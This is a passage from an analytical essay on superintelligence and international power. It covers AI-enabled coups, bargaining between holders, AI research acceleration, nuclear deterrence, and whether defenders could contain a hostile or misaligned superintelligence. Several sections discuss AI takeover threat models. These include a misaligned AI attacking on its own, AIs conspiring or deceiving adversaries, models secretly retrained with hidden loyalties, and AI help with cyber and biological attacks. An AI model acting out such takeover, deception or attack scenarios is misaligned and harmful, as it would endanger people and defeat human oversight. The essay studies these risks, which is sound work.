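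Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several institutions. Such refusals would help defeat a coup, as soldiers' disobedience did in 1991. They are a limited form of value alignment, but they would do little to stop people who own the weights and can secretly retrain the model, so outside checks and shared capabilities matter more.

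One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argued that a human attempt to seize power with AI would make a takeover by misaligned AI easier. Plotters would have to trust their AIs with weapons and government, and they couldn't easily use other people to monitor the AIs. A group in a hurry to take power is also unlikely to test its system carefully.

Governments still differ in how dangerous they are. A country with independent courts, a free press and several competing AI companies has more ways to notice a plot than a one-party state. In the debate under *China won't win the AI race*, one reader who distrusted the current American administration still preferred the heads of American AI companies to the Chinese Communist Party. The author replied that a government would probably take over the companies before they reached superintelligence. The values that mattered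 would then be those of whoever was in office, and a foreign government can't predict years ahead who that will be.

### Dividing instead of fighting

Actors who have superintelligence but hold different values may not need to fight over whose values win. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes two groups, deep ecologists and animal welfarists, that could either fight for total control or agree on a world that partly satisfies both. Unless their values are exact opposites, a compromise can usually give each group more than it would get, on average, by fighting.

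Suppose two holders of superintelligence are equally strong, and each one's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the world's resources. If they fight and the winner takes everything, each has an expected satisfaction of 0.5. If they split the resources equally, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71. If instead one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it does better with any share above 81 per cent than by fighting, and the weaker side does better with any share above 1 per cent. They can therefore agree on any division that gives the stronger side between 81 and 99 per cent, even if war would destroy nothing.

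The square root represents a holder that values each extra unit of resources less than the last. A government that wants security and prosperity for its citizens is probably like this, since it has little use for a distant galaxy. Forethought imagines a majority that uses the Milky Way for a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority that wants as much happiness as possible takes all the other reachable galaxies, so that each gets almost everything it wants. Two groups, one that values happiness and one that values wisdom, might even share the same resources by creating people who are both very happy and very wise.

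A holder that values every extra unit of resources equally gains much less from peace. It values an equal split exactly as much as an even chance of winning everything, so the only benefit of peace is avoiding the damage of war. Holders with similar values don't necessarily have more to trade. For example, two people who want everyone to worship, but disagree about which god, have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

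Governments often fail to make such bargains because they don't trust each other to keep their word. Superintelligent systems might solve this by making contracts that nobody can break. But the same technology would let a holder make threats it can't back out of. If one holder cares about animals and another doesn't, the second could threaten to torture millions of them unless the first gives up its resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future, and that the holders with the best values may lose the most because they are the least willing to threaten others.

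A peaceful division might also not last, because competition favours whoever cares only about power. Suppose two holders start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends part of its income on its citizens' happiness and grows by 8 per cent. After 50 years the first has 2.5 times as much as the second, and after a century more than six times as much.

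The more generous holder could copy its rival by reinvesting everything now and making its citizens happy later, when it was safe. A superintelligence should be good at waiting, so at first sight holders could compete equally well whatever their values.

A holder of superintelligence that cares what its successors will want loses more by waiting. It must check that each new AI it builds and each distant colony it founds still shares its aims. A holder that only wants its successors to be powerful can skip most of those checks and expand faster. Some human history fits this pattern, since several countries founded colonies that broke away and became very influential. If checking an AI's values became easy and reliable, most of this advantage would disappear. Holders could also agree to limit their growth, but one that cared only about power would keep the agreement only if it expected to lose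 more than it gained by breaking it.

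## Whether a lead becomes lasting dominance

The developer of the first superintelligence would have a lead, but a lead can be too small or too short to matter much. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to completely dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. If it gained a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear even those, and only this level clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

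A lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn better software into weapons or wealth. Rivals must also be unable or unwilling to stop the leader first by sabotage or war.

Bostrom thought that whether one project would reach superintelligence well ahead of the others depended heavily on how long AI took to get there from roughly human ability. If it took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had begun, but if it took decades, several would probably get there together. Delaney adds that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities. A country therefore doesn't win automatically by reaching superintelligence a week early, and a follower that stays nearly as capable as the leader is probably safe.

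### What a seven-month lead is worth

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Suppose AI triples the speed of the leader's research for six months, while the follower continues at the old speed. The leader makes 18 months of progress at the old rate and the follower makes six, so the gap grows to

7 + 18 − 6 = 19 months of old progress

If the leader keeps up the faster pace, the gap reaches 21 months a month later. By then the follower has reached the point where the leader's speed-up began. If it now gets the same speed-up, it follows the leader's path seven months behind, and the gap stays at

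7 × 3 = 21 months of old progress

The follower still gets each new capability seven months after the leader, as it does today, but it faces a leader three times as far ahead. Epoch estimates that AI capabilities now rise 14 points a year on its index, so the gap would widen from about 8 points to about 25. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

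A follower with fewer chips might only double its speed. The gap would then grow each month by a month of progress at the old rate, reaching 33 months after a further year. The leader's speed-up might also be temporary. If it lasted six months and the follower later had the same six-month speed-up, the gap would rise to 19 months and then shrink back to seven. The leader would have less than a year to do something decisive.

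### Whether research is speeding up

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its Claude models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants to give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view of its work. The main figure is based on a scale that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of the work at AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's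 main internal platform at any one time.

AI is clearly doing more of the work, but these figures don't show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose AI completes a share a of the work instantly, while people take as long as before over the rest. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

If AI did 26 per cent of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To triple the speed, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work instantly. In practice Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the slowest step still limits the whole process. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

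People also still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at judging what to work on. This gap may be shrinking. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

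*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. The condition is

b × r × 6.5 > 1

Here b is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and r is the extra research effort developers get from one more point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when its algorithms become e times as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so b is 1. Each extra point must then add at least 15 per cent to research effort.

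To estimate the actual figure, they start with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Spread over 16 points of progress, this comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so they conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch's more recent best guess was that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, b would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But a twofold gain in productivity, the upper end of what technical workers reported in another survey, would be only about 4 per cent a point. Research effort may also be more than tripling, which would raise the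 threshold again. It is therefore unclear from the available numbers whether developers are above or below the threshold. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a July note on the work, published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

METR, an outside evaluator, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but states that those models might already have crossed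 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A leader could triple its speed without reaching a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can race towards infinity only if the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth that doesn't meet this condition could still be faster than exponential, which might be enough to give the leader a large advantage.

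In an August 2025 forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. These forecasts may now be too low, because they were made before Claude led much of Anthropic's research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but considered automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

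### From software to power

An AI that is excellent at improving AI might not be equally good at winning wars. Cunningham and his co-authors think progress could accelerate first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields lag. A leader could then be years ahead on tests of AI research but have a much smaller lead in finding submarines.

Even a decisive invention takes time to produce in quantity. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946, but it had just nine of them. AI might eventually build robots and factories that build more robots and factories. Suppose the output of this automated industry doubles every D months, and a rival starts the same process seven months later from the same size. The leader's output is then larger by a factor of 2^(7/D):

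| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.06 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

To turn a seven-month head start into lasting dominance, the leader needs industrial growth far faster than any in history. China's economy took about seven years to double during its fastest decades, and at that pace a seven-month lead is worth very little. The rival may also start with more factories. China makes nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, much more than the United States, so an American lead in software might at first only make up for China's larger industry.

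New factories and data centres need power stations, transmission lines and permission to build. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A superintelligence might design better power stations and persuade more residents to accept them, but builders would still have to construct them. A dictatorship or a government at war could ignore local opposition.

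Weapons also take a long time to test. The United States chose its F-35 fighter design in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI could shorten this by using simulations to find faults, though a simulation of an enemy's defences is only as accurate as the leader's knowledge of them. Testing isn't always necessary. American scientists were so confident in the simple design of their uranium bomb that the air force dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test.

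The quickest way around these bottlenecks is a cyberattack, because software can be made without building a new factory. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The leader could also sell its AIs' work and buy other countries' products with the money. Either approach could give the leader a great deal of power within months, but a rival would still have its nuclear missiles.

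### The nuclear floor

A nuclear arsenal limits how much power a weaker state can lose, because a leading state that tries to conquer it may lose its own cities. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome this deterrent. Governments can keep the computers that command nuclear weapons physically separate from other networks. An attacker could send swarms of tiny drones to block the launchers, but Delaney expects dozens of warheads might survive and that the victim would probably fire them.

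China has about 600 warheads. If each one had the same independent chance x of surviving an attack and hitting a city, the chance that none got through would be (1 − x)^600. For the leader to be 90 per cent sure of escaping unharmed, x would have to be below about 1 in 5,700. Very few military operations are that reliable. But the chances might not be independent, since a single flaw in the command system could disable the whole arsenal. Equally, a single mistake by the attacker could warn the defender and ruin the whole attack.

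Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several ways AI might help a first strike succeed. Better sensors could reveal missile submarines, AI could find mobile launchers on land, and a missile defence could destroy whatever the strike missed. An AI could also deceive the other side about whether an attack was happening. A mature superintelligence might do all of this, and nobody has shown that it couldn't. But its owner could not test the whole plan without starting a war, and would have to trust the system's own estimate of success.

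A weaker state would probably respond if it saw its nuclear deterrent weakening. It could build more warheads, hide them better, or let computers launch them automatically if its leaders died. Automatic launch would make an accidental war more likely. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a government that expected to lose its arsenal in minutes would have a strong reason to break that agreement.

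Nuclear weapons may keep a state from being conquered but not from becoming much weaker. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. Whoever leads in AI could take over foreign markets, spy on everyone and win small disputes one at a time, because no government would credibly threaten nuclear war over lost sales or a hacked ministry.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

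A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a war can happen even if both sides are rational and well informed. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war now, would lose c in the fighting, and expects to keep v if it waits. It does better by attacking if

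p − c > v

Suppose a declining state and a leader are competing over something worth 1 to each of them. The declining state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. It expects to keep only 0.1 once the leader has become stronger. Attacking now is worth 0.2 to it and waiting is worth 0.1, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining state 0.3, since the leader would get 0.7 from the deal and only 0.4 from the war. But the declining state refuses the deal because it knows that the leader can cut that share back to 0.1 after becoming stronger.

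Nuclear weapons make this kind of war less likely because they make fighting now far more destructive and let a weaker state expect to keep more later. If the leading state works on a way to disable a rival's arsenal, the rival can no longer count on keeping more later, even though war would still be just as destructive now. The rival may then think that waiting is as dangerous as war. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt a rival to act before it loses the chance.

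In 1941 the United States and its partners cut off most of Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy expected to run short within about two years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, although many of its leaders doubted they could win a long war. Controls on AI chips could put China under similar pressure, but the comparison is loose because China makes some of its own chips, its army can fight without the newest ones, and it faces a nuclear power, which Japan did not.

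Most shifts in power don't lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries without fighting. That change took decades, so the two governments could settle one dispute at a time. A shift caused by AI might leave governments only months to do this, and a rival that can't see inside the leading companies has to guess how large the shift will be. Companies that hide their progress slow their competitors but may also make foreign governments fear the worst.

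The leader would naturally promise not to exploit its advantage, but other governments have good reason to distrust ordinary promises. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and 20 years later it seized Crimea. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI without the same restriction. This would be better than a promise alone because a later president would inherit the restricted AI. But China would have to check how the AI was trained and be sure that no unrestricted copy existed. Delaney also expects the United States to be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

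A dominant United States might still prefer trade to conquest. Delaney adds that defeating a rival could distract the country from much faster economic growth and expose its cities to any surviving missiles. These are sensible reasons for restraint, but they would no longer apply if an attack took little effort and carried little risk.

A leader can reassure its rival more credibly by giving up some of its advantage than by making a promise. It could share its models, let the rival buy enough chips to keep up, or agree to develop AI more slowly. Each step would be believable because it would reduce the lead. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 are much more modest. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that they include no verification or enforcement and would not change the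 balance of AI power. She sees them as a way to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. That is useful, but it does not address the risk of preventive war, which a state starts deliberately.

### Countries without a project

Middle powers may be unable to build a superintelligence or to stop someone else from doing so, but some are better protected than others. Russia is far behind in AI but has a huge nuclear arsenal, and Britain, France, India and Pakistan have smaller ones. The Netherlands has none, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Brazil and Indonesia have neither nuclear weapons nor a comparable role in chipmaking.

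The Dutch could refuse to supply a developer they feared, though the developer could keep using the chips it already had. They would also have to resist American pressure, which has led them to restrict sales to China. Most other countries have less to bargain with and could do little when two of Anthropic's models went offline in June.

Several middle powers could build a frontier project together. If it had a tenth of the leader's computing power, equally good algorithms and the same growth in spending, it would trail the leader by about nine months. If the leader then tripled its research speed and the others later did the same, that nine-month gap would equal 27 months of progress at the earlier pace. The joint project could still give its members good AI for their hospitals, industries and armies. This would make them less dependent on the leader, though it probably would not keep them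 safe from it.

Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If China became far stronger through AI, they might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for them. If the United States became dominant instead, it would need its allies less and could demand more from them. In either case, they might want their own nuclear weapons, and surveys already find that most South Koreans favour getting them. But a country that started building a bomb would shift the balance of power again, and its neighbours might try to stop it before the weapon was ready.

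## Whether defenders could contain a hostile superintelligence

If no leader becomes dominant, many governments, companies and groups may have a superintelligence. One of them might order an attack, or lose control of a system that then attacks on its own. The others would have to stop the attack.

The number of holders matters even if each one is very unlikely to cause trouble. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting a catastrophe. With n holders, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

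1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

This calculation assumes that all holders are equally dangerous and that they decide independently. But the same crisis could tempt many of them to attack at once, so attacks would cluster in certain years. In the extreme case, where each year either every holder attacks or none does, a thousand holders are no more likely than one to start a catastrophe, though it would be far worse. Later holders may also be more dangerous than earlier ones. The first nine would probably be large governments and companies, while the thousandth could be a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

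Deterrence could make each holder less likely to attack. For a thousand holders to be as safe as nine, each holder's yearly chance of attacking would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000. Fear of retaliation might achieve that with governments, but probably not with a cult that wants the world to end. Policing would instead stop attacks that had already begun. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, a thousand holders would cause a catastrophe in only about 1 per cent of years. People disagree about whether anyone could stop that many attacks when the attacker has a superintelligence.

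### Why the attacker might win

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks which kinds of weapon would make it hopeless to wait for an attack and then defend. He worries about weapons that make attack easier than defence, and about weapons with which a little more intelligence outweighs a lot more equipment. If two AIs fight with drones, for example, the less intelligent one might need only a few extra drones to compensate, or it might need a thousand times as many. A weapon of either kind becomes very hard to ban if people can also make it cheaply or secretly. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker too, but they are difficult and expensive to make.

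Tyre's main argument is that the attacker chooses how to fight. If defenders are safe from hackers and missiles but not from engineered diseases, the attacker will use a disease. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the same difficulty as a "many-to-one" problem, because defenders must secure many weak points and an attacker needs only one. If there are 20 independent ways to attack and each has a 90 per cent chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all 20 do is only 12 per cent. Tyre adds that new technology keeps changing whether attack or defence has the advantage, so a world that is safe this year may not be safe next year.

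One of Tyre's readers objected that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but that advantage at sea didn't win Germany the war. Tyre replied that attackers usually want to take a country rather than destroy it, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons. This answer works for a misaligned AI that has no use for people, but an AI's human owner who wants subjects, customers or intact cities has fewer weapons to choose from.

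Steve Byrnes reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" (2022), which considers what a careful group with its own AGI could do about a rogue one. The rogue system can break into computers, spread diseases or try to provoke a nuclear war, while the careful group has to obey the law, get other people's permission and restrict its own AI in case it goes wrong too. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd recommends the essay for its treatment of nuclear weapons, which he considers the biggest risk. An attacker wouldn't need its own arsenal if it could trick governments into using theirs.

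In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes wrote that he would still be pessimistic about an AI takeover even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution. That solution would protect the world only if everyone with a superintelligence used it, and if a thousand actors had one, some probably wouldn't.

Byrnes is most convincing about the early period, before anyone has strengthened the world's defences. Careful holders would be much better placed if they had a few years' head start and governments let them use it. Nuclear war is also less attractive to a human attacker, who has to live in the world afterwards.

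### Copying the attacker

Tyre accepts that a large number of fairly well-aligned AIs could defeat even the strongest system, provided that it is not far ahead of them, they do not conspire with one another, and the available weapons lack the properties he fears. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from a more optimistic premise, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. He supposes that a group of people could do whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-term future, with about the same success.

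Suppose the hostile side controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and everyone else controls the rest. If the majority divides into 99 equal groups, each is as strong as the hostile side and can copy its methods. For example, if the hostile AI gets rich by building factories, other people's AIs can build factories too. Each group should therefore do at least as well as the attacker, so the majority should keep about 99 per cent of the resources. Christiano adds that the majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority if it can stop that minority instead.

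He was mainly thinking about misaligned AI, but the argument also applies to an obedient AI with a hostile owner. In that case the other 99 per cent must agree on who is hostile. If the United States and China each regard the other as the main threat, there may be no majority to defend the world.

Christiano regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists 11 ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to align AI, in which case they can't safely use it to copy a rival's strategy. Others would remain even if every AI obeyed its owner. People need clean air and food, while an AI might not, so it could threaten to release a plague without fearing one in return. A reckless group with 1 per cent of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of them. The majority can't credibly make the same threat because it wants the world to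 survive. Persuasion could also favour some groups if simple, extreme ideas spread more easily than complicated ones.

The majority also wants to spend money on other things. If the hostile side puts everything into gaining influence and everyone else puts in only a tenth of what they have, the hostile side's share becomes

1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent

That would be a large gain for the attacker but still far from control. Herd's fear that the least scrupulous holder would move first is more serious. Decent people could copy a plan to cover the Moon with weapons factories, but they might hesitate until it was too late.

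The assumption is about who ends up with the most influence, so it offers little reassurance about an attacker who can destroy what everyone else wants to keep. If one group starts a pandemic, the other 99 can't stop it by copying the attack. They need a defence that works against that particular attack.

### How investment changes the balance

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. Analysts often express it as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attacking forces for every $1 million of defending forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change when both sides invest more, even if neither gets a new kind of weapon. This matters because AI could make both sides much more productive at the same time.

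One of their examples concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, because the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

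| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort on both sides helps the defender. When the defender has fixed all 100 flaws, the attacker has nothing to exploit, however much it spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same basic pattern when they allowed for flaws that get harder to find and for searches that overlap. Overlap helps the defender, so AI tools that tend to find the same flaws would help the defender too.

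The pattern appears when a defender can cover every route of attack and a fully covered route is safe. This is encouraging because such a defence could stop an attacker much more intelligent than the defender. But the period before the defence was complete might be very dangerous, and some kinds of attack may have too many routes to cover.

### Cyberattack

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, which gave defenders the kind of head start that Toner wants from an adaptation buffer. Willison reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more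 organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The 10,000 flaws also had to be fixed, and Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the model had found. Slow repairs can cancel the benefit of better searching. If both sides find all the flaws in the 100-flaw example but the defender has repaired only 60, the attacker can use the other 40, which is more than the highest figure in the table.

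A superintelligence could write and test the repairs itself, which would remove much of this delay. It might still have to wait for a hospital to restart its computers or a factory to replace a machine whose manufacturer no longer exists. The experience with Mythos Preview is therefore quite informative about repair delays in a world with superintelligence, but much less so about how many flaws a superintelligence would find that present models miss.

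In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a cyber range, in this case a simulated company network built for practice attacks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders to detect and remove the model, so the result shows only that an AI can carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network. The test did not measure how the model would fare against a network guarded by an equally capable AI, and we would need to know that to learn much about a world with many superintelligences.

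The history of the internet gives some support to the view that defenders could contain a hostile superintelligence. *The offense defense balance rarely changes* argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attack and defence much, and notes that viruses and ransomware have not come to endanger most of the internet. A commenter replied that the balance did shift, in favour of defence, when mathematicians invented the encryption that makes online shopping possible. Without it, the internet would be smaller, and people would still think it was mostly safe because they would never have put anything valuable on it. The commenter is probably right, which means that the internet has survived partly because of a lucky mathematical discovery.

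Good encryption may resist even a superintelligence, since intelligence doesn't help much if the underlying problem has no shortcut. But an attacker can deceive the person who holds the key. There is no obvious point at which a defender has fixed every human weakness, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left this kind of attack to future research.

### Biological attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe also left pathogens to future research, but their conditions suggest which defences are promising. A vaccine covers one disease or a few related ones, and an attacker can design a disease it doesn't cover. The defender also starts late. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. Even 90 days would be too long if an unchecked outbreak doubled every three days, because 30 doublings turn one case into about a billion.

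A superintelligence might design a vaccine within hours, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to deliver them, while the virus copied itself. The attacker could also release several diseases in several cities on the same day.

The air filters and ultraviolet lamps that Buterin recommends are better suited to this problem. A country can install them one building at a time until they cover most of the places where people infect each other. But they would do nothing against crop diseases, and they would have to be installed before an attack. The attacker seems to have the easier task in biology, at least until governments have spent a great deal on protection.

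The difficulty of making a pathogen is most of what protects people today. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI removes that difficulty. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The volunteers attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it.

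The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and later models may be more helpful.

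The trial is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A superintelligent adviser could watch a beginner through a camera and correct every mistake, or do the work itself in a robotic laboratory. It might also divide the work among commercial laboratories that didn't know what they were making. A hostile government with its own virologists already has the skills the volunteers lacked, and would instead want help designing the pathogen.

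### Physical force

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion resembles the one for software. For example, a border might have ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker might need more than twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two units, the defender puts 0.2 in each place, and the attacker fills two places and gets 1.2 units across. If each side has five units, the defender puts 0.5 in each place, and the attacker can't break through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention France's Maginot Line, which didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany went around it in 1940.

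Missiles are different. Let A be the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits. With one interceptor for each missile, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a thousand produce 100. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could field enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

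Christiano's majority has an advantage here because it has more factories. If it can build three interceptors for each missile, only one missile in a thousand gets through, instead of one in ten with a single interceptor. A larger coalition therefore seems better able to resist physical force than any other kind of attack, provided it notices the hostile holder's factories before they outgrow its own. A small country without allies would be in a much weaker position, as in Kokotajlo's example of France and the robot army.

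A working shield would create its own dangers. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, that missile defences can be very destabilising, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology. Missile defences can be destabilising because a country with an effective shield could attack others without fearing their response, a problem that air filters in schools don't create.

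Making attack harder may not help much if it doesn't go far enough. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then spend heavily on weapons and still fight large wars. In the model, an overwhelming advantage for attack makes war likely but quick and less costly. That result wouldn't apply to a weapon that could kill most of humanity, because a quick war would then be the worst outcome.

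### More nuclear states and more superintelligences

Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1981 Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread would make war less likely, because almost nothing a government could win is worth even a small chance of losing a city. Scott Sagan replied in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz, that the organisations controlling these weapons make mistakes. He argued that military officers may favour preventive war, leave their weapons open to attack or fail to prevent accidents.

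Sagan found a case from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 a guard at an American base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz could point out that the war stayed small, and Sagan could point out that it happened despite the weapons. In the calculation with a thousand holders, Waltz would expect the risk from each holder to fall as more states became able to retaliate, while Sagan would expect it to rise as less careful organisations joined.

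The absence of nuclear war since the bombing of Nagasaki is compatible with both a fairly safe world and a very dangerous one. The nuclear powers have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years since then. If each had a constant and independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of getting through those 500 years without one would be 61 per cent. If the risk were 0.6 per cent a year, the chance would still be 5 per cent. Across nine countries, a 0.6 per cent risk each would mean about a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war every year.

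Waltz's argument also depends on knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate, and superintelligence might remove both conditions. A missile can be traced to the government that fired it, and that government has cities to lose. An engineered virus could appear in an airport without anyone knowing who had made it, and a misaligned AI might have no cities to retaliate against. Waltz was writing about a few more states acquiring the bomb slowly, with time to become cautious, and did not claim that the world would be safer if a thousand private groups had one.

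## Whether a hidden project could be detected

A ban or a licensing system could keep the number of superintelligences small, but governments will obey one only if they can tell whether their rivals are cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task of checking for cheating into tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that people already own, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because inspectors would have to look for sites they don't know about.

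### Factories and registers

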